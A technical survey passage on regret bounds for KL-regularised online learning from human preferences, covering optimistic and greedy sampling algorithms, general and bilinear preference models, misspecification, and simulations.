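|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0 | 0.380 |
| Gibbs, η = 1 | 0.342 | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.548 | 0.084 | 0.464 |
| Gibbs, η = 5 | 0.820 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.920 | 0.202 | 0.718 |
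| Gibbs, η = 50 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.968 |

Regularised regret compares the learner with the Gibbs policy, not with the best answer. At η = 1, the Gibbs policy gives the worst answer 31% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.452 below that of the best answer, A. A learner that used this policy for a million rounds would have zero regularised regret but a reward regret of 452,000. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not have the best possible reward regret.

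### Why errors enter as squares

Suppose the learner uses the Gibbs policy for an estimated reward r̂, whose error is e(a) = r̂(a) − r(a). To see how regret depends on this error, consider the rewards r + γe, which change from the truth to the estimate as γ goes from 0 to 1. Let π_γ be the Gibbs policy for r + γe. Differentiating its shortfall with respect to γ gives ηγ times the variance of e under π_γ. By the mean value theorem, there is then some γ between 0 and 1 for which

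regret in the round = ηγ · Var_{π_γ}(e) ≤ η · E_{π_γ}[e²].

For small errors, the regret is about (η/2) · Var(e). In the example with η = 1, overestimating B by 0.1 adds about 0.0011 to regret, and overestimating it by 0.2 adds about 0.0047, about four times as much. An equal error on every answer adds no regret, because it leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged. This invariance suits learning from comparisons, which reveal only differences in reward.

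Without the penalty, regret can be as large as the estimation error. If B is worse than A by 0.1 and the learner overestimates B by slightly more than that, it switches entirely to B and loses 0.1. The penalty makes the policy change gradually as the estimates change, and near the maximum of J a small change in the policy barely changes J.

In the earlier proofs for optimistic learners, √T enters only when the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts a bound on the sum of squared uncertainties into a bound on the sum of the uncertainties themselves. The proof for a regularised learner can skip this step because it uses only the sum of squares. In the earlier linear example, the bound on the sum of squares was 230, while the bound on the sum of the uncertainties was about 15,200.

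### From √T to log T

The first guarantees for this objective did not use its curvature. For linear rewards, Xiong and colleagues needed on the order of d²/ε² comparisons to find a policy within ε of the best, which corresponds to the √T rate. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, trace this rate to a step in the earlier proof that uses only the fact that the learned policy maximises the optimistic objective. This step bounds regret by twice the sum of the exploration bonuses, as in a problem without a KL penalty.

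Tiapkin and colleagues obtained a faster rate in 2023, with a number of samples proportional to η/ε, but for a learner that only has to find a good final policy. In 2024, Zhao, Ye and colleagues obtained a similar rate in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Their two-stage method needs on the order of

(η²C² + η/ε) · log N

samples. With η = 1 and ε = 0.01, η/ε is 100, whereas 1/ε² is 10,000. But C measures coverage, which is roughly how well data from the reference policy inform the learner about every option, and it can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the reference policy almost never produces some type of answer, its data say little about the reward of such answers.

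The 2025 paper uses optimism to remove the coverage condition. It assumes that the learner observes a noisy reward for each answer instead of a comparison. In each round, its algorithm, KL-UCB, does the following.

1. Fit r̂ to past rewards by least squares.
2. Add a bonus b(x, a) to each option's estimate. The bonus is the uncertainty about that option, in the sense used to define the eluder dimension, multiplied by a factor of order √log(NT) and capped at 1.
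3. Draw an answer from the Gibbs policy for r̂ + b.

The bonus solves a difficulty in the quadratic bound, which averages the squared error over π_γ, while the learner collects its data with its own policy. With high probability, r̂ + b is at least the true reward everywhere, so the error e = r̂ + b − r is between 0 and 2b. Increasing γ to 1 shifts probability towards options with larger e. Because e is never negative, these options also have larger e², so the average of e² can only increase. It follows that

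regret in the round ≤ η · E_{π_t}[e²] ≤ 4η · E_{π_t}[b²],

where π_t is the learner's own policy. The eluder dimension limits the sum of the squared bonuses, and total regret is of order

η · d_E · log(NT).

Algorithms without a bonus need another way to relate the two policies, such as a bound on their likelihood ratio.

Zhao and colleagues extend the result to tasks with H steps. They replace the optimal policy with the learned one a step at a time, so each replacement is a single-step problem to which the quadratic bound applies. Each of these H problems contains the square of a sum of up to H errors. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this square is at most H times the sum of the squared errors, so the bound over all H problems gains a factor of H². The regret is of order ηH² d_E log(NTH), where d_E is now the sum of the eluder dimensions of all steps and N also counts the possible bonus functions. The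 class must also be complete, as in the analysis of Feng and Fu. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic rate comes with extra dependence on H.

### Comparisons in place of rewards

In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang and colleagues give two algorithms that learn from comparisons, BT-UCB for the Bradley–Terry model and GP-UCB for general preferences. Both draw the first option from the best policy under the current maximum-likelihood estimate, with no bonus, then choose as the second option the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. Adding a bonus to estimated preferences would break the rule that the two options' winning probabilities sum to 1, so GP-UCB uses uncertainty only to choose what to compare.

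Both algorithms have first-policy regret of order

min{ η · d_E · log(NT), √(d_E · T · log(NT)) }.

The proof for BT-UCB uses the spread of the reward errors, which is the largest minus the smallest. Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the exponential average of a bounded quantity, implies that KL(π_r̂, π_r)/η is at most η/8 times the square of this spread. Whichever option the learner draws first, its error differs from either the largest or the smallest by at least half the spread, so the most uncertain second option provides data about an error of that size. No factor exponential in η appears, because the proof never exchanges one policy for another.

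Rewards lie in [0, 1] here, so the curvature constant κ is only about 5. The proof converts squared errors in winning probabilities into squared errors in reward gaps. For a wider range of rewards, the same argument would therefore multiply the logarithmic bound by κ².

For general preferences, the learner plays a game against an opponent, and both face the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Let G be the regret in a round, and let ε be the largest error, over all options, in the estimated probability that the learned policy beats an option. Let D be the sum, over all options, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the learned policy and its strongest opponent assign to the option. For a single prompt, the proof has three steps.

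1. The learned policy is its own best opponent under the estimated preferences. Its loss to the true strongest opponent therefore comes only from estimation error, and G ≤ Dε.
2. By the same calculation as for the Gibbs policy, G equals the KL divergence between the learned policy and its strongest opponent, divided by η. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds D by the square root of twice this divergence, then gives D ≤ √(2ηG).
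3. Combining the two gives G ≤ √(2ηG) · ε, and hence G ≤ 2ηε².

Since D is at most 2, step 1 also gives G ≤ 2ε. The squared bound is smaller only when ε is below 1/η. A weak penalty therefore helps only once the learner estimates preferences quite accurately, which is why the regret bound is the minimum of two expressions.

Ignoring constants and logarithms of T, the logarithmic expression is smaller than the √T expression once T exceeds about η² d_E log N. With d_E = log N = 10 and η = 50, as in the earlier InstructGPT example, this happens at about 250,000 comparisons. With η = 5, it happens at 2,500. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fast rates help to explain why fine-tuning succeeds with only tens of thousands of samples, but at η = 50 the √T expression is still smaller at that sample size.

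Choosing the second option also requires a search over all possible options, which for free-form text would itself need an approximation.

### How much of the dependence on K remains?

Ji and colleagues determine the best possible regularised regret, up to logarithmic factors, for K unrelated options when the learner observes noisy rewards. Their version of KL-UCB gives each option a bonus that shrinks like the inverse square root of the number of times the learner has shown it. The table leaves out constants and, for the upper bounds, logarithms of K.

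| | Strong penalty, η ≤ √(T/K) | Weak penalty, η ≥ √(T/K) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | ηK log² T | √(KT log T) |
| Lower bound | ηK log(T/(η²K)) | √(KT) / log K |

At the boundary η = √(T/K), ηK and √(KT) are equal. In the strong-penalty case, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by about a factor of log T. Ji and colleagues conjecture that this factor comes mainly from proving a bound that holds with high probability in every round.

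The upper bound follows from the quadratic decomposition. After n observations of an option, the squared error in its estimated reward is about 1/n. Summing 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … for each of the K options gives about K log T. The squared bonus contributes another logarithmic factor, and multiplying by η gives the bound. The general result of Zhao and colleagues gives ηK² log² T for the same problem, because log N and d_E are both of order K log T.

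Ji and colleagues ran simulations with four options and a million rounds. Without a KL penalty, the worst regret over a range of reward gaps grew like √T. With the penalty, its growth slowed over time, and a stronger penalty slowed it more.

Both lower bounds grow with K, but for different reasons. In the weak-penalty case, the hard problem again has one slightly better option hidden among K. Here too, the factor of K under the square root comes from exploration, not log N, and no algorithm can avoid it when the penalty is this weak.

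With a strong penalty, that problem becomes easy. If the reference policy is uniform, the optimal policy gives every option a probability of about 1/K, and misjudging one of them by Δ adds only about ηΔ²/K to regret. Over T rounds, with Δ of order √(K/T), the total is of order η, with no factor of K. Ji and colleagues therefore need a harder problem, in which half the options each have a reward slightly above or slightly below 1/2, independently of one another. After t rounds the learner has seen each option about t/K times, which is too few to detect differences of √(K/t). It misjudges a constant fraction of the K/2 options, so its regret in that round is of order

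K · ηΔ²/K = ηΔ² = ηK/t.

Summing over t gives ηK log T. The size of the hardest difference changes with t, so the full proof draws the rewards from a continuous interval. This makes a single family of problems hard at every stage.

In this problem, log N is also proportional to K, because the learner must determine K/2 independent signs. The factor of K in the lower bound may therefore come from estimation alone. The result shows that K cannot be removed for unrelated options, but it does not rule out a bound for general classes that, when the penalty is strong, depends on log N and not on the eluder dimension. Some dependence on log N is necessary, since the 2024 paper by Zhao, Ye and colleagues proves a lower bound of order η log N for problems with many contexts and two options.

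The constants and logarithms also matter. By Hoeffding's lemma, a learner that always uses the reference policy has regret at most ηT/8. With T = 1,000,000 and all constants set to 1, the upper bound ηK log² T is below ηT/8 only when K is less than about 650, whatever the value of η.

### When no candidate is correct

All these guarantees assume realizability. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classes that only approximate the true reward. The misspecification ζ is the smallest number such that some candidate is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and option. For example, a linear class has a positive ζ if the reward depends on an interaction between two features. The learner still competes with the Gibbs policy for the true reward, which it may be unable to represent.

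The quadratic decomposition suggests that the penalty also reduces the regret caused by a wrong model. If a learner uses the Gibbs policy for a candidate within ζ of the truth, its errors span at most 2ζ, so by Hoeffding's lemma its regret is at most ηζ²/2 per round. Without a penalty, a learner that always chose the candidate's best option could lose up to 2ζ per round. With ζ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the bounds on total regret are 12.5 with the penalty at η = 1 and 1,000 without it. At η = 50 the first bound rises to 625, so a weak penalty helps much less. These figures apply to a learner that has already found the best candidate, and one still searching may lose more.

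Hong and colleagues prove a regret bound for an optimistic algorithm similar to KL-UCB. The bound includes a term for ζ and reduces to Zhao and colleagues' result when ζ is zero. The main guarantee requires the learner to know ζ in advance, because the bonuses must cover the model's error as well as random noise. For tasks with several steps, the theorem requires some candidate to be within a known distance of each target the algorithm tries to fit. It also assumes, without proof, that the confidence intervals are valid and that the uncertainties shrink as needed. Both results assume that the learner observes rewards, so they do not cover a learner that receives only comparisons.

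## Greedy sampling under KL regularisation: removing the eluder dimension

With a KL-regularised objective, an optimistic learner has a regret bound of order η · d_E · log(NT), where d_E is the eluder dimension, so the guarantee is weak when the reward class is rich. The learner also has to find the most uncertain comparison in every round, which is difficult when the options are texts. Greedy sampling avoids this search by acting on the current best estimate. If the KL penalty is strong enough, its regret bound grows like a power of log T and does not contain the eluder dimension.

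Without a KL penalty, greedy sampling can fail. Suppose A has reward 0.5 and B has reward 1, but B loses its first few comparisons and the learner's estimate for it falls to 0.2. A greedy learner then shows A twice in every round and never corrects its estimate of B. With a KL penalty, the learner instead samples from the Gibbs policy for its estimated rewards. This policy gives some probability to every option that the reference policy π_ref can produce, so B keeps appearing in comparisons.

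### The algorithm and its first guarantee

Each round of the algorithm by Wu and colleagues has four steps.

1. For a new prompt, draw the first option from the current policy and the second from π_ref.
2. Record which option the person prefers.
3. Refit the reward function, or the preference function if there is no hidden reward, by maximum likelihood on all comparisons so far.
4. Make the best policy under the fitted function the next policy.

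Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy in step 4 is the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward. Under general preferences, it is the equilibrium policy π, which is its own strongest opponent in the regularised game. It satisfies

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(η P(a, π)),

where P(a, π) is the probability that a beats an option drawn from π. Since π appears on both sides, there is no direct formula for it. Wu and colleagues start from a guess and repeatedly substitute it into the right-hand side, which converged in their experiments.

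For both models, they state a bound on first-policy regret of order e^η · d_E · log(NT), but their appendix gives larger factors than e^η. The factor for the Bradley–Terry model is of order η e^(2η). For general preferences, Wang and colleagues trace the factor in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* and find η e^(3η) + η³ e^(9η). At η = 1 this is about 8,100, whereas e^η is 2.7. The e^(9η) term arises because the proof switches from one policy to another several times to bound the difference between the learned policy and its strongest opponent. Each switch can multiply the error by e^η, and the proof then squares the result.

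### A proof in three steps

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that the same algorithm has a bound that does not depend on d_E. Their proof for the Bradley–Terry model assumes that rewards lie in [0, 1] and that the class contains N candidate rewards, including the true reward r.

The first step uses the quadratic bound from the previous section, by which the regret in a round is at most η times the average squared error of the fitted reward r̂. The average is over the options drawn by π′, the Gibbs policy for some mixture of r̂ and r. Because an equal error on every option adds no regret, the proof can subtract the average error under π_ref, which gives

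regret in round t ≤ η · S_t, where S_t = E[(Δ_r̂(z) − Δ_r(z))²].

Here z compares an option from π′ with an option from π_ref, and Δ_r(z) is again the reward gap that r predicts.

The second step bounds S_t using past data. Let E_i be the average over the comparisons that the learner could have drawn in round i. With probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood guarantees in every round that

Σ_{i<t} E_i[(Δ_r̂(z) − Δ_r(z))²] ≤ 24e² · log(2NT³/δ).

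This is the step at which log N enters. The factor e² comes from converting errors in winning probabilities into errors in reward gaps.

This inequality concerns the policies that collected the data, but S_t concerns π′. The proof can change from one to the other because all of them are Gibbs policies. In the formula for a Gibbs policy, exp(η r(a)) and Z both lie between 1 and e^η, so every option's probability is between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. The likelihood ratio of any two Gibbs policies is therefore at most e^(2η). It follows that S_t is at most e^(2η) times the expected squared error in any past round, and also at most e^(2η) times the average over all past rounds:

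S_t ≤ 24e^(2+2η) · log(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1).

The third step adds up the rounds. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1) is at most 1 + log T, so regret is of order

η e^(2η) · log T · log(NT).

### What replaces the eluder dimension

In the greedy proof, e^(2η) log T replaces the eluder dimension. If all past policies almost never produced an option, the current policy almost never produces it either, so an error about that option adds little regret.

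In the running example, A, B and C have rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and π_ref gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose a learner wrongly believes that A has reward 0 and C has reward 1.0. At η = 1, its policy still produces A 9.5% of the time, so it collects plenty of data about A. The optimal policy produces A 3.6 times as often. At η = 5, the learner produces A only 0.25% of the time, and the optimal policy produces it about 330 times as often. The upper bound on this ratio is e² = 7.4 at η = 1 and e^10 = 22,000 at η = 5.

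The proof also assumes that prompts come from a fixed distribution. In the earlier example, there are a million equally likely prompts, B is the better answer on all but one, and the eluder dimension is about a million. If the reward gap is 1 and η = 1, then after a million rounds the logarithmic bound for optimism is about 28 million and the greedy bound is about 2,800, ignoring constants. The exceptional prompt comes up about once in that time, so an error on it adds little regret. If the distribution of prompts kept changing, small errors on past prompts would not guarantee small errors on new ones.

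The greedy bound still depends on the difficulty of estimation, through log N. For K unrelated options, a class that includes every possible reward to an accuracy of 1/T has about T^K members, so log N is about K log T. With K = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, this is about 13,800. The bound therefore grows in proportion to K for unrestricted rewards, which agrees with the lower bound of Ji and colleagues. The saving applies to classes in which log N is much smaller than d_E.

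The learner's own policy contributes little to this result. Wu and colleagues also study a learner that receives a fixed set of comparisons and can't collect more. If both options in every comparison came from π_ref, their theorem for the Bradley–Terry model requires on the order of

η e^(2η) · log N / ε

comparisons to find a policy within ε of the best. This gives the same 1/t rate as the online proof, although the learner never shows anyone an answer from its own policy. The guarantee therefore depends on the randomness of the reference policy, which already produces every relevant option often enough when the penalty is strong.

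### General preferences

Without a hidden reward, an error in a preference function can't be split into separate errors for the two options, so the first step needs a different argument. Let π_t be the learned policy, π̃ its strongest opponent in the regularised game, and G the regret in the round. For a single prompt, G = KL(π_t, π̃)/η, as in the analysis of GP-UCB. The proof for GP-UCB can use the largest error over all options because the algorithm selects the most uncertain second option, but the greedy learner draws its second option from π_ref, so its proof must use an average error.

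Let ε² be the mean squared error in the predicted winning probability when the first option comes from π_t and the second from π_ref. Let Q be the sum over all options a of (π_t(a) − π̃(a))²/π_ref(a), which measures how far π_t is from π̃. Wang and colleagues combine two inequalities.

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, G ≤ √Q · ε.
2. Both policies give each option at most e^η times its reference probability. The KL divergence between them is then at least e^(−η) Q/2, so Q ≤ 2η e^η G.

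Together these give G ≤ 2η e^η ε². Changing from past policies to π_t multiplies the error by at most another e^(2η), and summing over rounds gives regret of order

η e^(3η) · log T · log(NT).

The same inequality also improves the bound that contains the eluder dimension. Here ε² is the error on the kind of comparison the learner makes in round t, so no change of policy is needed. Regret is therefore also of order η e^η · d_E · log(NT). At η = 3, ignoring constants, the factor in front of d_E falls from about 1.4 × 10^13 in the appendix of Wu and colleagues to about 60.

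### How strong does the penalty have to be?

Ignoring constants, the greedy bound for the Bradley–Terry model is smaller than the logarithmic bound for BT-UCB when e^(2η) log T is less than d_E. For general preferences, the greedy bound is smaller than the corresponding bound for GP-UCB when e^(3η) log T is less than d_E. The table gives the eluder dimension above which greedy sampling has the smaller bound when T = 1,000,000.

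| η | KL weight 1/η | Bradley–Terry | General preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 102 | 277 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 5,600 | 112,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.7 × 10^9 | 1.5 × 10^14 |

For rewards that are linear in ten features, d_E is of order 10 · log T, or about 138, so the greedy and optimistic bounds are similar at η = 1, and the optimistic bound is smaller at η = 3. In the class with a single good option among 1,000, d_E is about 1,000, so the greedy bound is about a tenth as large as the optimistic bound at η = 1 but more than five times as large at η = 3.

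Wang and colleagues define d_E as a sum of T terms that are each at most 1, so it can't exceed T. With a million rounds, the greedy bound for the Bradley–Terry model therefore can't be the smaller of the two bounds for any class when η is above 5.6 (a KL weight below about 0.18). For general preferences, the threshold is η = 3.7.

Developers appear to use much smaller KL weights. Li and Yan cite weights of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which correspond to η between 50 and 100. At η = 50, e^(2η) is about 3 × 10^43. *AGPO* (2026) reports tests of even smaller weights in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics. On a standard problem set, the model's first answer was correct 76.3% of the time with a weight of 0.001, 76.8% with 0.0005 and 77.2% with no penalty, although performance declined in long runs without a penalty. The rewards came from checking answers, not from human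 preferences, so the result shows only how weak a useful penalty can be. The values of η above also assume rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards span a range of 10, the likelihood ratio can be as large as e^(20η), so the same KL weight provides much less protection.

Constants weaken the bounds further. With η = 1, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the greedy bound after a million rounds is about 1.04 million, whereas a learner that always used π_ref would have regret of at most 125,000. The greedy bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 11 million rounds, or about 920 million at η = 3. The bound for BT-UCB also has large constants, but including the constants in both bounds still raises the crossover at η = 1 from an eluder dimension of 102 to about 565.

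### Is an exponential factor necessary?

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on η is fundamental. A simple example shows that some exponential factor is unavoidable for greedy sampling. Suppose π_ref produces a rare option with probability e^(−η) and a common one otherwise. The class contains two candidate reward functions. Both give the common option reward 0, but one gives the rare option reward 0 and the other gives it reward 1.

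The second candidate is true, but the learner starts with the first. Under the first candidate, both options are equally good, so the learner's policy is the same as π_ref. Both candidates fit the data equally well until the learner compares the rare option with the common one, which takes about e^η/2 rounds on average. Until then, the theorem allows the learner to break the tie by keeping its current estimate.

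Each of these rounds adds about (log 2)/η to regret. If the run is long enough, the expected total is about 760 at η = 10 and 8.4 million at η = 20. BT-UCB would almost certainly compare the two options in the first round, because the candidates disagree only on that comparison.

The exponential factor in the Bradley–Terry bound can, however, be reduced from e^(2η) to e^η. As the previous section showed, regret in a round is at most η times the variance of the reward error under π′. A variance is never larger than the mean squared distance from any fixed value. If that value is the error of an option c, and c is drawn from a past policy π_i, regret is at most

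η · E[(e(a) − e(c))²],

where a comes from π′ and e is the error of the fitted reward. Drawing a from π_ref instead reduces this average by a factor of at most e^η. The result compares one option from π_i with one from π_ref, which is exactly the comparison that the learner made in round i. The published proof changes from π′ to π_i instead, and so needs the larger ratio.

With this change, regret is of order η e^η · log T · log(NT). The example above shows that the factor e^η is nearly the best possible for this algorithm, apart from powers of η and logarithms. The improvement raises the largest useful η at a million rounds from 5.6 to 11.2, still well below the values for InstructGPT.

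Even when the penalty is weak, the exponential factor matters only if π_ref makes some good option very rare, as can happen when a language model almost never writes the best answer. No probability exceeds 1, so π′ can make an option a at most 1/π_ref(a) times as likely as π_ref does. If π_ref is uniform over K options, this ratio is at most K, however large η is.

### One good option among 1,000

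In the class with a single good option, every unregularised learner must search through the options, and its worst-case regret grows at least like √(KT). A strong KL penalty removes this difficulty by reducing how much the learner gains from finding the good option.

Let K = 1,000, let the good option have reward 1 and the others 0, and let π_ref be uniform. By the formula for the value of the Gibbs policy, a learner that always uses π_ref has regret in each round of

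(1/η) · log(1 + (e^η − 1)/K) − 1/K.

The first term is the best achievable value and the second is the expected reward of π_ref, which incurs no penalty.

| η | Good option's probability under the optimal policy | Regret per round of using π_ref | Regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0007 | 717 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.0053 | 5,300 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.313 | 313,000 |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 0.654 | 654,000 |

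At η = 1, even a learner that knows the good option shows it less than 0.3% of the time. Always choosing it would raise the expected reward by almost 1 but incur a penalty of (log K)/η, which is 6.9. Finding the rare option therefore hardly helps. The learner should choose it most of the time only when η exceeds about log K.

At η = 1, a learner that never learns anything has a regret of only 717 over a million rounds, while the greedy bound, even without its constants, is about 2,100. Low regret at η = 1 therefore does not mean that the learner has solved the search problem. At η = 20, failing to find the good option causes about two-thirds as much regret as it does without a KL penalty, and the published bound contains e^40 (about 2 × 10^17).

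The greedy learner should still do much better than this at η = 20. The uniform reference policy supplies the good option as the second answer about once in 1,000 rounds, whatever the learner believes. The good option wins 73% of its comparisons with the others. By a rough calculation, 60 such comparisons are enough to distinguish it from the other candidates, and collecting them takes about 60,000 rounds. Even if the learner never produced the good option before then, its regret would be about 40,000. The refined bound reflects this by replacing e^40 with K = 1,000.

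### Charging for the reference answers

These guarantees all bound first-policy regret. If regret also counted the answers drawn from π_ref, it would grow linearly. In the running example at η = 1, the reference policy has a value of 0.380 and the optimal policy 0.464. Averaging regret over both answers therefore adds 0.042 per round, or 42,000 over a million rounds, even if the learned policy is optimal from the start. At η = 5, the same calculation gives 169,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this extra regret disappears only if π_ref is already optimal, which happens when all the answers it can produce for a prompt have the same reward.

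The learner could avoid the linear cost by drawing both answers independently from its current policy. The variance argument still works, but the proof now has to replace an option from π′ with one from the past policy π_i, which requires the full likelihood ratio of e^(2η). Regularised two-option regret is then of order

η e^(2η) · log T · log(NT).

This variant therefore has the same order of regret as the published theorem, even though it also counts the regret of the second answer. The extra factor of e^η, compared with the refined bound, covers cases where the learner's policy almost never produces an option that π_ref would produce more often.

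Neither version bounds the loss in reward alone, so a service where the reward of every answer matters would need a larger η, which weakens the guarantee.

### Simulations

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB, the optimistic algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, on a small artificial problem with three prompts, three options and a class of five candidate rewards. They ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over ten random seeds for each of ten values of η between 0.5 and 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret for small and moderate η, but KL-UCB did better when η was large. They attribute this change to the greedy policy concentrating on inferior options when η is large.

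The learners in this experiment observed rewards instead of comparisons, so greedy sampling did not draw a second answer from π_ref. That second answer supplies much of the exploration in the preference setting. The experiment therefore does not show at which η greedy sampling would start to fail there.

The experiment also can't test whether regret is independent of the eluder dimension. With nine combinations of prompt and option, d_E is at most about 66 if the constant λ in its definition is 1. Ignoring constants, KL-UCB would have the smaller bound from η = 3, where e^(2η) log T is about 3,400. Greedy sampling may instead have done well at moderate η because KL-UCB's exploration bonus was too large. If KL-UCB used the bonus from its theorem with δ = 0.01, the bonus for an option could stay at its maximum until the learner had observed that option about 250 times for the same prompt.

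Wu and colleagues ran experiments with comparisons and found a different ranking. The experiments used six options, described prompts and options by five features each, and set η = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the optimistic learners added small bonuses, with multipliers of 0.3 and 0.5. For general preferences, an exact optimistic method required too much computation, so they approximated it by sampling several answers from the current policy and using the winner of a tournament as the second option. Over five repetitions, regret grew at similar rates under greedy sampling and optimism, but ended slightly higher under greedy sampling. Greedy sampling also converged in additional runs with η = 2 and η = 3.

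These results suggest that a well-chosen bonus can help a little even when the penalty is strong. Wu and colleagues argue that greedy sampling is still attractive because it avoids the computation that optimism requires, and they call for larger experiments comparing the two. Their tests only use η between 1 and 3, where the penalties are much stronger than those cited for InstructGPT.

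## Other regularisers, bilinear preferences and scoring only the top answer

The proofs of logarithmic regret in the last two sections use the formula for the Gibbs policy, which holds only for the KL penalty. Two papers from 2026 replace this penalty with other regularisers and still obtain fast rates. A third keeps the penalty but scores only the answer with the highest learned reward, and bounds the total regret by a constant.

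### Preferences from a skew-symmetric matrix

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, give each option a known vector φ of d features, with length at most 1. Option a beats option b with probability

μ(φ_aᵀ Θ φ_b),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix and μ is a known increasing function with μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1, such as the logistic function. The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping the two options therefore reverses the sign of the score, and the two winning probabilities sum to 1.

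The bilinear model can represent cycles. Suppose answers A, B and C lie on a circle at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the score is 0.8 times the sine of the angle from the first answer to the second. The matrix Θ is then 2 × 2, with 0.8 and −0.8 off the diagonal. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability σ(0.69) ≈ 2/3, as in the three-rater cycle. The model also includes linear Bradley–Terry rewards as a special case if every option has an extra feature with a constant value.

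The matrices in both examples have rank 2. The rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even, and Lee and colleagues assume that it is at most 2r. When r is small, the learner has far fewer parameters to estimate. With d = 100, an unrestricted skew-symmetric matrix has 4,950 free entries, while one of rank 2 has 197 degrees of freedom.

### Why the error still enters as a square

As in the analysis of general preferences under a KL penalty, the learner plays a regularised game, and its policy's regret G is the shortfall against that policy's strongest opponent. Let π̂ be the equilibrium policy for the estimated matrix Θ̂, let π̃ be its strongest opponent under the true preferences, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. A simplified proof for a single prompt has three steps.

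1. Under the estimated preferences, no opponent has an advantage over π̂. So G is at most the amount by which Θ̂ overstates the probability that π̂ beats π̃.
2. Θ̂ makes no error about π̂ playing against itself, because skew-symmetry fixes that probability at 1/2. Errors therefore matter only to the extent that π̃ differs from π̂, which gives G ≤ L·D·ε. Here L is the largest slope of μ, and ε is the root-mean-square length of (Θ̂ − Θ)φ for options drawn from π̂.
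3. The opponent's objective is linear in its policy except for the regulariser. If the regulariser is strongly convex, the objective rises at least quadratically with distance from its minimum, so G ≥ mD²/(2η) for some constant m > 0.

Combining the last two inequalities gives

G ≤ 2ηL²ε²/m.

The KL penalty has m = 1. Earlier proofs for online fine-tuning with general preferences relied on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but this argument works for any strongly convex regulariser, including negative entropy and the chi-squared divergence. Without a regulariser, step 3 doesn't limit D, which can then be as large as 2, and the bound is linear in ε. The published theorem has an extra term of order ε², which comes from a Taylor expansion of μ.

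### What feature coverage replaces

The greedy algorithm of Lee and colleagues refits Θ by maximum likelihood in every round. It draws the first option from the equilibrium policy for that estimate and the second from a fixed exploration policy ρ. The error ε can involve opponents in any direction of feature space, but the learner sees only opponents drawn from ρ, so the proof requires ρ to cover every direction.

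The feature-coverage assumption requires the average squared component of φ under ρ to be at least C_min > 0 in every direction. For a single prompt, it follows that

‖(Θ̂ − Θ)φ‖² ≤ (1/C_min) · E_ρ[(φᵀ(Θ̂ − Θ)φ̃)²],

where φ̃ is the feature vector of an option from ρ. The right-hand side contains the squared error on the kind of comparison that the learner actually makes. The elliptical potential lemma then bounds the sum of these errors. The score is linear in the d² products of two features, so estimation and exploration each contribute a factor of d². Leaving out κ, first-policy regret is of order

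min{ η d⁴ (log T)² / C_min, d² √T log T / √C_min }.

This bound still includes a factor for exploration, with d² log T in the role of the eluder dimension, but coverage removes the exponential factor. For the KL penalty, the greedy sampling bound of order η e^η · d_E · log(NT) becomes about η e^η d⁴ (log T)² in this class. The bound here has 1/C_min in place of e^η.

Lee and colleagues omit C_min from the bounds in their conference abstract, which makes the dependence on d look milder than it is. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so C_min is at most 1/d. Even with the best possible coverage, the two bounds are therefore of order η d⁵ (log T)² and d^2.5 √T log T. With d = 10 and η = 1, and ignoring other constants, both bounds fall below T only after about 21 million rounds.

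Coverage may also be much worse than 1/d. If some feature that affects preferences almost never varies under ρ, C_min is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful. Lee and colleagues argue that sampling from several language models, or at several temperatures, produces a reasonable variety of answers. They also note that the prompts must cover the feature space.

### Explore first, then commit

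A second algorithm in the same paper, an explore-then-commit method, uses the low rank. It draws both options from ρ for the first T₀ rounds. It then estimates Θ once, penalising the sum of the singular values to favour low-rank matrices, and draws both options from the resulting equilibrium policy in every later round.

After T₀ comparisons, the squared error ε² is of order r/(C_min⁴ T₀), leaving out κ and log d. Exploration adds regret of order T₀, and the remaining rounds add about Tηε². The two amounts are equal when T₀ is of order √(ηrT)/C_min², which is therefore also the order of the total regret. Using the linear error bound instead gives regret of order

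r^(1/3) T^(2/3) / C_min^(4/3),

which does not depend on η. If C_min is left out, r = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the first bound is 1,000 at η = 1 and 7,100 at η = 50, while the second is 10,000.

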